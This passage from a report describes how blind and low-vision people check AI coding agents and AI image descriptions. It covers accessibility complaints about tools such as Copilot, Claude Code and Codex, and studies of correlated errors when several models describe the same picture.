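All ten developers finished the task, one of them by pasting the instructions into the chat and slightly adjusting the result. The birthday program was much easier for Copilot than Chen and colleagues' tasks, so the study is better evidence about interruptions than about how well people catch errors. The paper prints nearly the same long remark under two participants' numbers, so it may not always be clear who said what.

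One blind developer did catch an important error in Copilot's first version of the program, which assumed that the next birthday would always be in the current year. On 5 December, a program with this error would give minus 279 days until a 1 March birthday, when the right answer is usually 86. He knew to look for it because he had seen Copilot make the same kind of mistake before. He compared himself to an airline pilot, who lets the plane fly itself most of the time but has to watch where it is going. A beginner might have tested the program only with a birthday later in the same year, got the right answer and missed the error.

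### Judging software by using it

Someone who can't read code can still judge a program by what it does. Aaron Preece, a screen-reader user at the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) with essentially no coding experience, describes doing this in AFB's *DIY Accessibility* (2026). He used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to make a computer game work with his screen reader. Codex examined the game's files, proposed a method and implemented it in a test copy.

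Preece then played the game and gave Codex a detailed report of what was wrong or missing. He has done this more than ten times. When a new feature made the game slow, he told Codex when and where the slowdown happened, and Codex found the cause and fixed it without removing the feature. He also asked for a debugging tool that lists the pieces of text on each screen of the game. He could then tell Codex exactly which pieces should be read aloud and when, and he could check the result without understanding the code.

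This works well because Preece has years of experience testing software for accessibility and can hear at once whether the game reads out the wrong thing. But he acknowledges that he can't assess the code itself, which could have security or privacy problems that never show up in play. This kind of testing can also miss faults like the one in the payment program, which works perfectly if someone tries it only with approved payments.

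*Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026) describes how five blind and low-vision people used Copilot's coding agent over two months to create 37 phone tools that interpret the camera's view, such as a mail sorter and a tool for finding an Uber. All five were confident with technology and co-wrote the paper, so they aren't typical users.

The creators tested their tools in real situations and sent Copilot what one of them called "experience reports", describing what he had tried, what had happened and what he had expected. The creator of the mail sorter first tried it on a few letters she already knew, so she could tell whether its answers were right. When a tool failed, some of the creators gave the same job to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT also failed, they blamed the limits of AI models, and if it succeeded, they blamed their tool. This is a clever way to locate a fault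 without reading code, though a different model could fail for a different reason.

Fixing one problem could cause another. One creator was happy with the accuracy of his car finder but found it slow, so he asked Copilot to make it faster. Copilot replaced the tool's AI model with a faster, less general one. The tool became very fast, but its accuracy "got really bad". He noticed because he kept using the tool and paying attention to its accuracy. If he had tested only its speed, he would have missed the problem.

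Using the tools also couldn't answer every question their creators had. The creator of the mail sorter worried that a tool she didn't fully understand might be sending her pictures to another website. A sorter that did this could still sort her mail perfectly. On another occasion, she noticed while using a tool that it was ignoring her reasons for considering a letter worth opening. She had to read the code to discover that those reasons were missing from the instructions the tool sent to the AI model each time.

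## Accessibility complaints about coding agents

Chen and colleagues observed 16 people using one coding assistant, so we can't tell from their study whether other agents cause the same trouble. Public complaints cover more products and come from people doing their ordinary work. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (Haque and Csallner, August 2026) collects complaints about five tools: GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the AI code editor Cursor, and the open-source coding agent OpenCode.

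### From 2,652 candidates to 600 reports

Most of the complaints came from public GitHub trackers for bug reports and feature requests. Cursor doesn't use a public tracker for these, so Haque and Csallner searched its forum. They took posts made up to 15 June 2026, discarded duplicates and anything not in English, and kept posts with terms such as "screen reader", "low vision", "contrast" or "font size". That left 2,652 candidates, many of them irrelevant because the search terms also matched phrases such as "in contrast".

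Haque and Csallner then used three AI models, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to check whether each candidate described a barrier for people with impaired vision. They kept only the 600 candidates that all three models accepted. All three rejected 1,639, and the results were mixed for the other 413.

They also checked 100 candidate reports by hand, without seeing the models' answers. Of 50 reports that the models had accepted, they confirmed 47, were unsure about two and rejected one. They agreed with the models on all 25 of the rejected reports they checked. But 11 of the 25 disputed reports they checked were relevant. If that proportion holds for all 413 disputed reports, the study left out about 180 relevant complaints. It also missed anyone who described a barrier without using a search term, such as by writing only "I can't tell when it has finished".

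Software then grouped the 600 reports by their wording. The largest group, with 262 reports, was about screen readers and other assistive technology. Another 215 were about colour and contrast, and 90 were about text size, layout and similar settings. The remaining 33 didn't fit a group. Haque and Csallner read 50 reports from each group, so their descriptions of particular failures are based on 150 reports. They don't give a count for each failure.

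### Losing the dialog, the reply and the end of the task

Some of these failures directly affect whether a person can oversee an agent. Users described permission dialogs that lost keyboard focus, so their key presses went elsewhere before they could reach the buttons. A sighted user can click the buttons with a mouse instead. If the agent waits for an answer, losing the dialog mostly wastes time. But a programmer who has to hunt for it twenty times a day has a good reason to turn off approvals, which lets the agent act without waiting for an answer.

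Other users couldn't find the agent's latest reply. One NVDA user of Codex tried to move up from the input box to the last response, but landed far back in the conversation and could reach the end only by moving line by line. Shah (2026) described what sounds like the same fault in a mailing-list post, *Focus issue in Codex*, and added that it began once a session was long enough. A "scroll to bottom" button sometimes appeared, but pressing it seemed to do nothing. The fault slows users down, and a listener who lands on an old reply may also take it for the new one. If the agent reported an hour ago that every test had passed, the old reply could be dangerously reassuring.

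Terminal agents caused further problems because they keep changing text already on the screen. For example, a program may repeatedly redraw a symbol, called a spinner, to show that it is working, and a screen reader may treat each redraw as new text. Users complained of confusing speech, interrupted reading and screen readers that froze. Some redraws also moved the terminal's view away from the text users were reading. Skipped lines are probably the worst problem for a reviewer. Listeners can hear that speech is garbled and go back, but they may not notice a missing line in a diff if the lines around it make sense together.

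One visually impaired Codex user, who worked with Apple's VoiceOver, had no way to tell when the agent had finished. The user periodically copied the terminal's output into another text editor and had it read aloud to listen for differences. At 300 words per minute, a 1,000-word transcript takes more than three minutes to hear, and the only new text may be a sentence at the end. If nothing has changed, the user still doesn't know whether the agent has finished, is working silently or is waiting for permission. This was report number 150 in a tracker that had passed 26,000 by June 2026, so it describes an early version of Codex.

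Users who could read the code couldn't always act on it. In Visual Studio Code's Accessible View, one user could reach generated code but couldn't insert it into a file from there. Users had to close the view and find the code again in the chat. If a reply contained several similar pieces of code, they could easily insert one they hadn't reviewed. Other buttons appeared only under the mouse pointer, which also shut out people who control the computer by voice.

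Software changes could fix every failure in this group. An agent can play a sound when it finishes, and an "insert" command can work wherever the user can read the code.

### Diffs that depend on colour

Reviewers who look at the screen can also lose part of a diff. A colour-blind OpenCode user wrote that their main difficulty was telling added lines from removed ones. Suppose an agent has moved the line that sends the money in the payment program, and the diff marks the old and new versions only with red and green backgrounds. Someone who can't distinguish the two colours sees this:

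```
        send_payment(payment)
    send_payment(payment)
```

The upper line is the old, correct one, inside the "if" block. A reviewer who mistook the lower line for the old one would think the agent was fixing the bug it was introducing. Diffs usually put the old line first, which helps, but a reviewer shouldn't have to rely on that. Some users asked for a simpler diff that marks changes with symbols or line numbers instead of blocks of colour. In this example, a minus sign beside the upper line and a plus sign beside the lower one would show which was old and which was new.

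People who can distinguish the colours had trouble with them too. Some tools used muted backgrounds that blended with the colours of the code, while others used bright ones that tired the eyes during a long review. Many tools hard-code some colours, which can clash with the user's terminal theme. One Claude Code user found that certain annotations in code were nearly the same colour as the dark background and appeared only when selected. A low-vision reviewer may not know the annotations are there. Users also reported approval dialogs with too little contrast between the text and the background.

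Enlarging the text could create further problems. Users often could enlarge the chat only by zooming the whole application, which sometimes hid controls or left little room for the code. One OpenCode user who needed very large fonts found that the text fixed at the top squeezed the conversation into a small area. Other users complained that the interface cut off agents' names, making it hard to tell which agent was active. This is more serious when there are several agents, because the user may stop or correct the wrong one.

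### Comparing the tools

The five tools drew different kinds of complaint, and their developers handled them differently:

| Tool | Reports | Largest group of complaints | Closed | Closed by a bot | Maintainer commented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Visual Studio Code | 122 | Screen readers (92%) | 86.9% | 10.7% | 66.4% |
| Claude Code | 263 | Colour and contrast (55%) | 87.5% | 73.8% | 4.2% |
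| OpenCode | 57 | Colour and contrast (54%) | 84.2% | 43.9% | 19.3% |
| Codex | 71 | No clear majority | 33.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Cursor | 87 | Text size and layout (40%) | Not available | Not available | Not available |

Copilot may be closer to the best than the worst of the five for screen-reader users, despite the complaints about it. People who can't use a product tend to leave it and stop complaining. One NVDA user preferred Cursor's AI but felt "forced" to use Copilot because it was more accessible, so this person's screen-reader complaints would tend to be about Copilot.

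A few people who file many reports can also raise a tool's total. Five people wrote 54 of the 122 Copilot reports (44%), whereas the top five reporters for each of the other tools wrote at most 14% of its reports. Haque and Csallner suggest that the five Copilot reporters may have been testing its accessibility systematically. If so, their testing partly explains why Copilot has more complaints than the other tools.

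We can't estimate how common a barrier is from the trackers, because they don't show how many people with impaired vision use each tool or how many of them run into the barrier. A single report may describe a fault that affects only one unusual terminal, or one that thousands of people have tolerated without reporting.

The closure figures are just as easy to misread. Claude Code's tracker has a much higher closure rate than Codex's, but bots did most of the closing, typically after about a month. Human closures took a median of about seven hours. The bots may have waited because of a rule about inactive reports, though Haque and Csallner didn't examine the rules. People who close a report on GitHub can give a reason, such as "completed". That label applied to 11.3% of the closed Claude Code reports and 66.7% of the closed Codex ones. As a share of all reports, Codex therefore has the higher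 completion rate, at more than one in five compared with roughly one in ten for Claude Code.

Closing a report, even as "completed", doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. For example, Hinderer wrote in March 2026 that users had already reported three times, once on Linux and twice on macOS, that screen readers couldn't track Claude Code's cursor. All three reports had been closed and locked, which stops further discussion, but the problem remained. The screen reader mode that Anthropic announced in July corrects it.

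### Fixes and gaps up to December 2026

Every complaint about Claude Code in the study predates the screen reader mode, because Haque and Csallner stopped collecting complaints in June. The mode addresses several of them. Anthropic says it turns spinners into static text, redraws only what has changed, and presents tables as sentences that pair each heading with its value. Everything it prints stays in the terminal's history, so the user can go back over it. In some terminals, a keyboard shortcut jumps from one turn of the conversation to the next. Apple's Terminal doesn't support this, so VoiceOver users there have to search for the label "you:".

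The terminal bell would have saved the VoiceOver user the copying. It rings when Claude Code finishes a reply, when it needs an answer, and when a tool finishes after running for more than five seconds. But the bell sounds the same each time, so the listener still has to check the text to learn whether the agent is done or waiting for permission. Anthropic also warns that some terminals turn the bell off by default. The mode doesn't turn on automatically when a screen reader is running, so a new user has to find out that it exists.

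Claude Code has separate settings for people who use their sight, including colour-blind-friendly themes and an option that keeps the cursor visible for screen magnifiers. Anthropic has to explain that this option, called CLAUDE_CODE_ACCESSIBILITY, doesn't turn on screen reader mode.

Visual Studio Code has had a partial remedy for lost permission dialogs since the previous year. Microsoft's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025) describes a new command that moves the keyboard focus to the dialog or announces that no confirmation is needed. Without that announcement, a listener who finds no dialog can't be sure that there isn't one. The February 2026 release stopped moving the focus automatically when the agent asks a question in screen reader mode, and added a shortcut for moving between the question and the chat box. Users can also choose whether the Accessible View includes the model's reasoning.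 Leaving it out makes a reply quicker to hear, but a reviewer may want it when a change looks odd.

Some of this support is also available in a separate Visual Studio Code app for managing agents, which was still a preview in April 2026. Visual Studio Code added spoken help and keyboard shortcuts for reaching the changes, the files and the agent's settings. The same release included an experimental control for approving several actions in sequence without scrolling through the conversation. This control should save listeners a lot of searching, but it also makes it easier to approve several actions without listening to them.

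In April 2026, the terminal settings for Codex in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* offered separate switches rather than a full screen-reader mode. Users could turn off animations, which were on by default. Traut explains in *Added feature switch to disable animations in TUI* that this switch exists because the animations can interfere with screen readers. An earlier attempt by another contributor had stalled. The spinner in the window's title had its own setting. Users could also choose the terminal bell for notifications, but these were meant for when the user was in another window, so someone listening in the terminal may not have heard them.

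OpenAI's settings also allow a "guardian subagent", rather than the user, to review approval requests. This would spare a blind programmer a difficult dialog, but the programmer would then rely on another AI to check the requests.

Each company is partly inventing its own solution because, as GitHub points out, terminals have no comprehensive accessibility standard like the one for web pages.

Cursor seems to be furthest behind. According to a reply written on the company's behalf in the forum thread *Lack of Accessibility Options*, accessibility "isn't where it should be right now". The reply gave no date for better screen-reader support, and described keyboard and voice access to the approve buttons as only "on our radar". In *Accessibility Issues with Screen Readers in Cursor*, a blind programmer couldn't read the AI's suggestions at all, but had no such trouble in Visual Studio Code.

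Cursor is built on Visual Studio Code but doesn't get all of its improvements straight away. In *Accessibility issue*, an NVDA user needed tens of keystrokes to get from the chat back to the code, because the usual Visual Studio Code shortcut left the focus stuck in the list of files. The user's copy of Cursor dated from 19 April 2026 but was based on Visual Studio Code 1.105, although Microsoft had released version 1.116 four days earlier. Unless Cursor's developers had copied the newer accessibility features across separately, the user did not yet have those in Visual Studio Code's February release, which came out on 4 March.

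## Checking image descriptions without seeing the image

A blind programmer who doubts a line of code can reread it character by character, but a blind person can't check an AI's description of a photograph against the photograph this way. If an app reports that the label on a pill bottle gives the dose as 100 mg, they can't compare that claim with the label. The same problem arises with screenshots and diagrams at work. A better screen reader wouldn't solve it, so people have to check the description indirectly.

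### Touch, context and a phone call

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 25 blind people and one person with low vision about apps that use AI to describe photographs. All 26 used Microsoft's Seeing AI, and seven also used Be My AI, which is built on an OpenAI model.

The quickest checks used other senses. An app described one package as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the package's owner could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Another person heard that a shirt was light blue but recognised it by its fabric as their lavender one. Touch is a good check on a camera because they fail in different ways, but it can't check printed text, such as whether the dose on a label is 100 mg or 200 mg.

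People also relied on context. One was so used to hearing web addresses end in "dot corn" that they corrected it to "dot com" without thinking. Context helps people catch mistakes that produce nonsense, but it is less help when a mistake is plausible. For example, Seeing AI turned the date "10/01" into an instruction to complete some paperwork by October 1st, when the real date was January 10th. If the app had read out the digits, the listener might have noticed the ambiguity.

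Context can also make people doubt a correct description. A school employee was suspicious when Be My AI described a vending machine in the staff room, because they had never come across one in a staff room. A colleague confirmed it was there.

Some interviewees tried the apps in places they already knew. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it name brands that the bar didn't sell. People can learn from such tests what kinds of mistakes an app makes, but not whether a particular description is wrong.

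People checked important matters with sighted friends or relatives they trusted, and smaller ones with whoever was around, such as the driver who had come to pick them up. Others compared several apps, but this didn't always settle the question. When one person photographed a room, one app identified an object as a clock and another identified it as a hat, so the person wasn't sure it was either. Asking the same app again may not help. Be My AI called one user's white cane a hiking pole, and gave the same answer when the user asked whether it was a white cane.

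In the most decisive check, someone dialled the extension number that Be My AI had read out for their work phone, to see whether the phone would ring. They reached the school counsellor instead. This was validation rather than review, and it would have exposed the mistake even if every app had misread the number in the same way.

### Nine descriptions instead of one

Comparing apps by hand takes time. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a system that automates the comparison. It sends a photograph to three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and asks each for three descriptions. The user can listen to all nine as a list, or hear a summary of where the descriptions agree, where they conflict and which details come from only one model. For one photograph of a room, the summary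 noted that Claude had described a bed and Gemini an armchair or couch. A third option merges all nine into one long description with the alternatives side by side, such as a table top of "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%)".

Fifteen blind people who regularly used AI image descriptions tested the system on nine images, including a map of Americans' European ancestry, a washing machine's control panel, some medication and an outfit. Each participant heard a single description for three images, the list for another three, and the summary with the merged description for the other three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, meaning anything that was wrong, speculative or an opinion.

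| | One description | List of nine | Summary and merged description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flags per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Total flags | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Claim was incorrect | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claim was speculative | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Flag was mistaken | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Claim was an opinion | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Comment was irrelevant | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

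Chen, Iyer and Pavel report that their summary made people 4.9 times as good at identifying unreliable claims. That figure is 118 divided by 24, which includes flags on claims that were fine. Among flags on factual claims, 18 of 23 were right with one description, 69 of 86 with the list and 91 of 104 with the summary. Counting only these correct flags gives a similar ratio of 5.1.

Most of the improvement seems to come from hearing several descriptions rather than from how they are presented. The list and the summary each produced significantly more flags than a single description, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two.

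A bigger problem with the 4.9 is that nine descriptions contain more claims than one, so there are more mistakes to find. Suppose every description has two mistakes. For people who hear one description, the average of 0.4 correct flags per image would be 20% of the mistakes. If the mistakes in all nine descriptions are different, there are 18 to find, and the summary's average of two correct flags would be 11%. If the descriptions share some mistakes, the percentage is higher. The paper doesn't give the total number of mistakes, so we can't tell what share people caught with any of the three formats. Some of the extra catches may also be of little use, because a mistake that appears only in the ninth description would never have misled someone who heard just the first.

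### What made people suspicious

People who had only a single description had little basis for judging it. They made 13 of their 24 flags because details were missing, and five because the wording sounded uncertain. One participant thought the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's lyrics was very reliable because it never used words like "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Two participants treated length and detail as signs of quality. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models readily write detailed descriptions of images they were never given, so these are poor guides.

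With several descriptions, people relied almost entirely on inconsistencies between them to spot mistakes, which accounted for 112 of the 118 flags with the summary. This usually worked but caused some false alarms. One participant flagged a correct figure for Romania on the ancestry map because only some of the models had mentioned it. The map contains more numbers than most descriptions would include, so an omission is much weaker evidence of a mistake than a contradiction.

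The fall in perceived reliability is harder to interpret, because lower trust is an improvement only if the descriptions deserved less trust. Chen, Iyer and Pavel chose difficult cases, such as blurry photographs, charts that models tend to misread and questions of taste. Without some easy cases, we can't tell whether the summary would also lower people's trust in a description that was entirely correct.

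The system has some weaknesses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, merges the descriptions, so the listener relies on it to detect conflicts between them. All nine descriptions also come from the same photograph, so blur or glare may affect them all. Participants said they normally retake a photograph when they doubt a description, which deals with this problem better. The models also tended to avoid describing people's appearance, which left little to compare.

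Still, 11 of the 15 participants ranked the summary first. Most found the list too much because, as one said, "you have to remember all of them". The summary's section on agreements was also reassuring, and one participant felt "pretty secure" about anything all the models agreed on.

### How much agreement is worth

Whether that participant was right to feel secure depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each read the dose on a pill bottle correctly 90% of the time, and their only mistake is to confuse 100 mg with 200 mg. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

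Now suppose that glare covers part of the label in 50 of every 1,000 photographs, and all three models misread those labels. Each model also misreads about 5% of the rest, independently of the others, so it is still right about 90% of the time.

| Out of 1,000 photographs | Independent mistakes | Some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 729 | 808 |
| All three models wrong | 1 | 50 |
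| Models disagree | 270 | 142 |

With independent mistakes, only 1 in 730 unanimous answers is wrong, but with shared mistakes, 50 in 858 are wrong, or about 1 in 17. Agreement still helps, because a single model would be wrong 1 time in 10. But a listener who treated agreement as near-proof would accept the wrong dose far more often than they expected. Asking six more models wouldn't help if they misread the same 50 labels.

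Disagreement between models is more dependable than agreement. If one model reads 100 mg and another reads 200 mg, at least one is wrong, however similar the models are. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of image models, trained to mark false passages in AI descriptions, that came first in three of four languages in a competition. The models also tended to disagree where human judges disagreed, so a conflict may mean that the picture is ambiguous rather than that a model has failed.

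### How often models make the same mistakes

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, compared small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 17,056 multiple-choice questions about photographs. They counted a question as wrong only if the model failed it on all three attempts. In each pair of models, both failed 32–37% of the questions that at least one failed. If the two models made equally many mistakes, each shared about half of its mistakes with the other, as in the pill-bottle example. If two models each failed 15% of the questions independently, both would fail only about 8% of the questions that at least one failed.

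When both models failed, they made the same general kind of mistake, such as miscounting, 71–76% of the time. Their answers could still differ. If one model counts three chairs and the other counts five, the disagreement warns the listener. Some shared mistakes may also be errors in the benchmark's own answers, which would cause correct responses from both models to be marked wrong.

Models can share a mistake because they answer from general knowledge instead of the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of animals with one extra leg, and the models counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time. Nine descriptions of a five-legged dog might well agree on four legs. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) looked for questions on which a model makes little use of the image. Pairs of models tended to do this on the same questions, and to get those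 questions wrong together. The correlation averaged 0.51 for models from the same family and 0.37 for models from different families, so choosing models from different companies helps somewhat.

Asking one model several times is a weaker check. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths in an image and answer with a sequence of eight colours. Many wrong answers were possible, yet when two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. The nine descriptions in Chen, Iyer and Pavel's system therefore provide less evidence than nine independent descriptions would.

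Asking the opposite question as a check doesn't solve this. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on pairs of opposite questions about visual illusions, such as whether two things were the same and whether they were different. Claude models answered 86–89% of the pairs consistently, but in 27–30% of all pairs both answers were wrong.

Researchers have measured agreement more thoroughly with text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes:

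```
effective votes = n / (1 + (n - 1) × r)
                = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)
                = 2.2
```

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between the errors of two models. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right about 290 of them, or 90.9%. Nine independent models of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, but those people were divided on many items, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.

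Someone who compares answers from several models can miss mistakes the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The 87% figure is probably too high for photographs, because an open-ended description can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

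Measuring models in pairs can also make a large group look safer than it is. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Kohli's models were right about two-thirds of the time individually and 90.9% of the time when they all agreed, so their agreement was useful evidence, though much weaker than a count of nine votes suggests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) goes too far in concluding from similar results that agreement between model families is "itself not evidence of correctness".

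Users of these summaries would need to know how often today's best models make the same false claim about photographs taken by blind people, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Error rates after GPT-4o

All three models in Chen, Iyer and Pavel's experiment are now old, but there is good evidence from everyday use for one of them, GPT-4o. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's initial descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, as were 34.6% of its answers to questions about text and graphics. The mistakes were often hard to notice, such as giving a dose as 100 mg instead of 200 mg, and participants rated the app's trustworthiness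 at 3.76 out of 5. An accurate first description could give people too much confidence in the answers to their follow-up questions, which they ask when they need a particular detail.

Tests of newer models use much harder material. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected questions that students found easy but that leading AI models had got wrong around October 2025. On the questions with images, Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong about 33% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 41%. No model got more than 60% of the object-counting questions right. There were only about 43 questions with images, and the students had chosen them to make AI models fail.

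*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) is another stress test of how often models make things up. The overall rate was 27.7% for GPT-5.2, no better than the original GPT-5's 26.0%, and 32.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. For questions about whether an object was in the picture, the rates were lower, at 14.5% for GPT-5.2 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary photographs, where newer models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did. Nobody seems to have repeated the diary study with a better model. But better models may make agreement harder to interpret. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which studied text models, found that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated. If the same is true of image descriptions, a listener would hear fewer contradictions as models improve, and the models would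 agree on a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

### Following an answer back to its source

Another way to check an answer is to trace it to its source. Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer built a system for doing this with scientific papers, described in *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026). A large model, GPT-5.6 Sol in their main example, reads a paper once and writes detailed descriptions of its figures, tables and equations. A small model on the reader's laptop then answers questions from those descriptions and links to the ones it used. Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer warn that these links "do not establish that an answer is correct".

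A small model can misreport a correct source. One figure in a paper on gravitational waves shows two black holes approaching each other, with their relative velocity on the left axis and their separation on the right. The stored description labeled the axes correctly, but the small model SmolLM2 swapped them in its answer. A reader could have found the contradiction by opening the link, but the rest of the answer, about how the two quantities change, was correct, so they would have had little reason to look. The system rejects answers containing numbers that appear in neither the question nor the source, but swapping two labels adds no new numbers.

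The links lead to the large model's description, which can also be wrong, and a blind reader can't compare it with the original figure. If the large model misreads a value, the system may store the same wrong value in every file, and its check that the files agree will still pass. A reader who follows the link will then find the same mistake and seem to have confirmed the answer. This is an extreme case of shared error, because the small model got its answer from the same description the reader uses to check it.

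The evaluation seems to contain an example. In one test, Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer gave the small models a two-sentence summary of the black-hole figure instead of the stored descriptions. The summary puts separation on the left axis and velocity on the right, which contradicts their own account of the figure. A model that repeated the summary accurately would have given a wrong answer that its source supported.

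The four small models scored between 4 and 13 points out of 18 on one paper and between 5 and 12 on the other. Larger models would probably do better, but Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer wanted the system to run offline on an ordinary laptop. No blind people have tested it yet, so we don't know whether they would find the links practical to follow. Because the descriptions are prepared in advance, a sighted expert could compare each one with the original figure once, and every later reader would benefit. The prototype doesn't yet include this step.

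## Blind professionals checking diagrams, interfaces and 3D models

Software teams put a lot of information into pictures, such as flowcharts, slides and screenshots of code. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals about using AI at work, 30 in mid-2024 and nine in early 2025. The models people used at the time included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

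All 39 had used AI for work, and almost all used it to interpret visual material. Many became more independent as a result. One presses a key combination to turn a colleague's screenshot of code back into text. Another used to ask sighted people in design reviews to describe everything on the screen and everything missing from it, but they couldn't tell what was missing without knowing what was supposed to be there. This person now asks an AI whether particular items are present. A third, who has never seen a computer screen, can now discuss layouts in the terms sighted colleagues use.

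Some of the AI's answers were easy to check. One participant pasted about 1,000 lines of code into ChatGPT, which found missing parentheses on line 998. The participant fixed the line and the program worked. A chart description usually can't be tested this way.

### Bar charts and flowcharts

One participant put his confidence in AI readings of tables and bar charts at "80% or 90%, something like that". This is his impression rather than a measured accuracy rate. If it's about right, one or two descriptions in ten are wrong, and the listener doesn't know which. Sometimes the listener can ask for the spreadsheet behind the chart and read the numbers directly instead.

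Participants found AI less helpful with flowcharts, especially when they didn't already know the process. One called flowcharts "the worst one". Part of the reason may be that the meaning of a flowchart depends on where its arrows go. Suppose someone has drawn the faulty payment program, which sends payments that nobody approved. The chart's connections, written out as text, are these:

```
Approved? -- yes --> Log payment
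Approved? -- no ---> Send payment
Log payment -------> Send payment
```

In the correct chart, the "no" arrow would lead to the next payment. An AI might accurately describe either chart as having a decision about approval, a step that logs the payment and a step that sends it. That description would miss the bug because it doesn't say where the "no" arrow leads.

Some drawing tools generate charts from text like this, and a blind reviewer who has the text can check every connection without the picture. Text also helps people who have to produce diagrams. *Accessibility of Collaborative Programming for Blind and Visually Impaired Developers* (Pandey, 2023) reports an interview with a developer whose manager wanted component diagrams, which show how the parts of a program fit together. The developer called this his "number one challenge in programming". They agreed that he would describe the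 components in writing, which he can check himself, and the manager would help him turn the description into a diagram.

### The cost of asking a sighted colleague

When a picture has no underlying text or data, asking a sighted person is often the only way to confirm an AI's description of it. But one of the main reasons blind professionals use AI is to avoid asking for this kind of help. Cha and colleagues call this the "verification catch-22".

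Asking for help takes two people's time, and one participant suggested adding up both hourly rates. The same participant said that asking gets harder each time, and described AI as "the colleague that doesn't get annoyed at me". Asking can also reveal that someone is blind. Another participant said he had lost projects many times after clients learned he was blind, so he uses AI partly to keep them from finding out.

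Company bans on AI can make the problem worse. Eight participants worked for companies with such bans, and five of the eight admitted using AI anyway. Those five would find it awkward to ask a colleague to check the AI's answers.

Several participants thought they were more exposed to invented content than sighted colleagues were. One described blind people as "the group that's probably least able to tell" when an AI is making things up. Cha and colleagues didn't interview sighted professionals or count errors, so they couldn't measure the difference. The participants are very likely right about pictures, because a sighted colleague can compare the description with the original. With text, the extra risk may come from using AI for more tasks. One participant used it to analyse log files, the records that programs keep of what they have done, and worried that sighted colleagues read theirs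 without AI. An AI mistake would then make only the blind colleague "look stupid".

Participants reduced the burden of asking for help by doing as much as they could first, and some used AI only for low-stakes work. AI can also make the request smaller. A colleague can answer "Does the 'no' arrow go to 'Send payment'?" in a few seconds but might need ten minutes to describe the whole flowchart. This works only if the blind reviewer knows which arrow to ask about.

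### Reviewing code together

Code is text, but whether a blind programmer can review a colleague's code without this kind of help depends largely on the software. One of the 22 developers Pandey interviewed used an accessible code-review website and took part like everyone else. At his previous job, the review system was so inaccessible that the company hired a sighted person to help him use it, and just sharing his comments took him a couple of hours a day.

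Pair programming is harder. One programmer, the driver, types the code while the other, the navigator, reviews it by watching and commenting. Blind developers told Pandey that they could drive but couldn't easily navigate, because their colleagues' computers usually had no screen reader. This left them typing code rather than reviewing it. One developer got round this by having a colleague send him the code and the error message as text. He read them on his own computer and found what he believed was the mistake.

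*CodeWalk* (2022) describes features that Pandey and other researchers added to Live Share, a Visual Studio Code extension that lets people edit the same code from different computers. Live Share already showed each person where the other was working, but only through coloured cursors, so a blind developer had to keep asking which line a colleague was talking about.

With CodeWalk, the blind developer's cursor follows the colleague's. Clicks signal movement from line to line, and a rising or falling tone signals the direction. When the colleague has stopped for 1.5 seconds, a voice speaks the line number. If the blind developer moves the cursor to read something else, CodeWalk stops following until the developer has been inactive for ten seconds. A similar pause might help people whose coding agent moves the reading position while they are listening to a diff.

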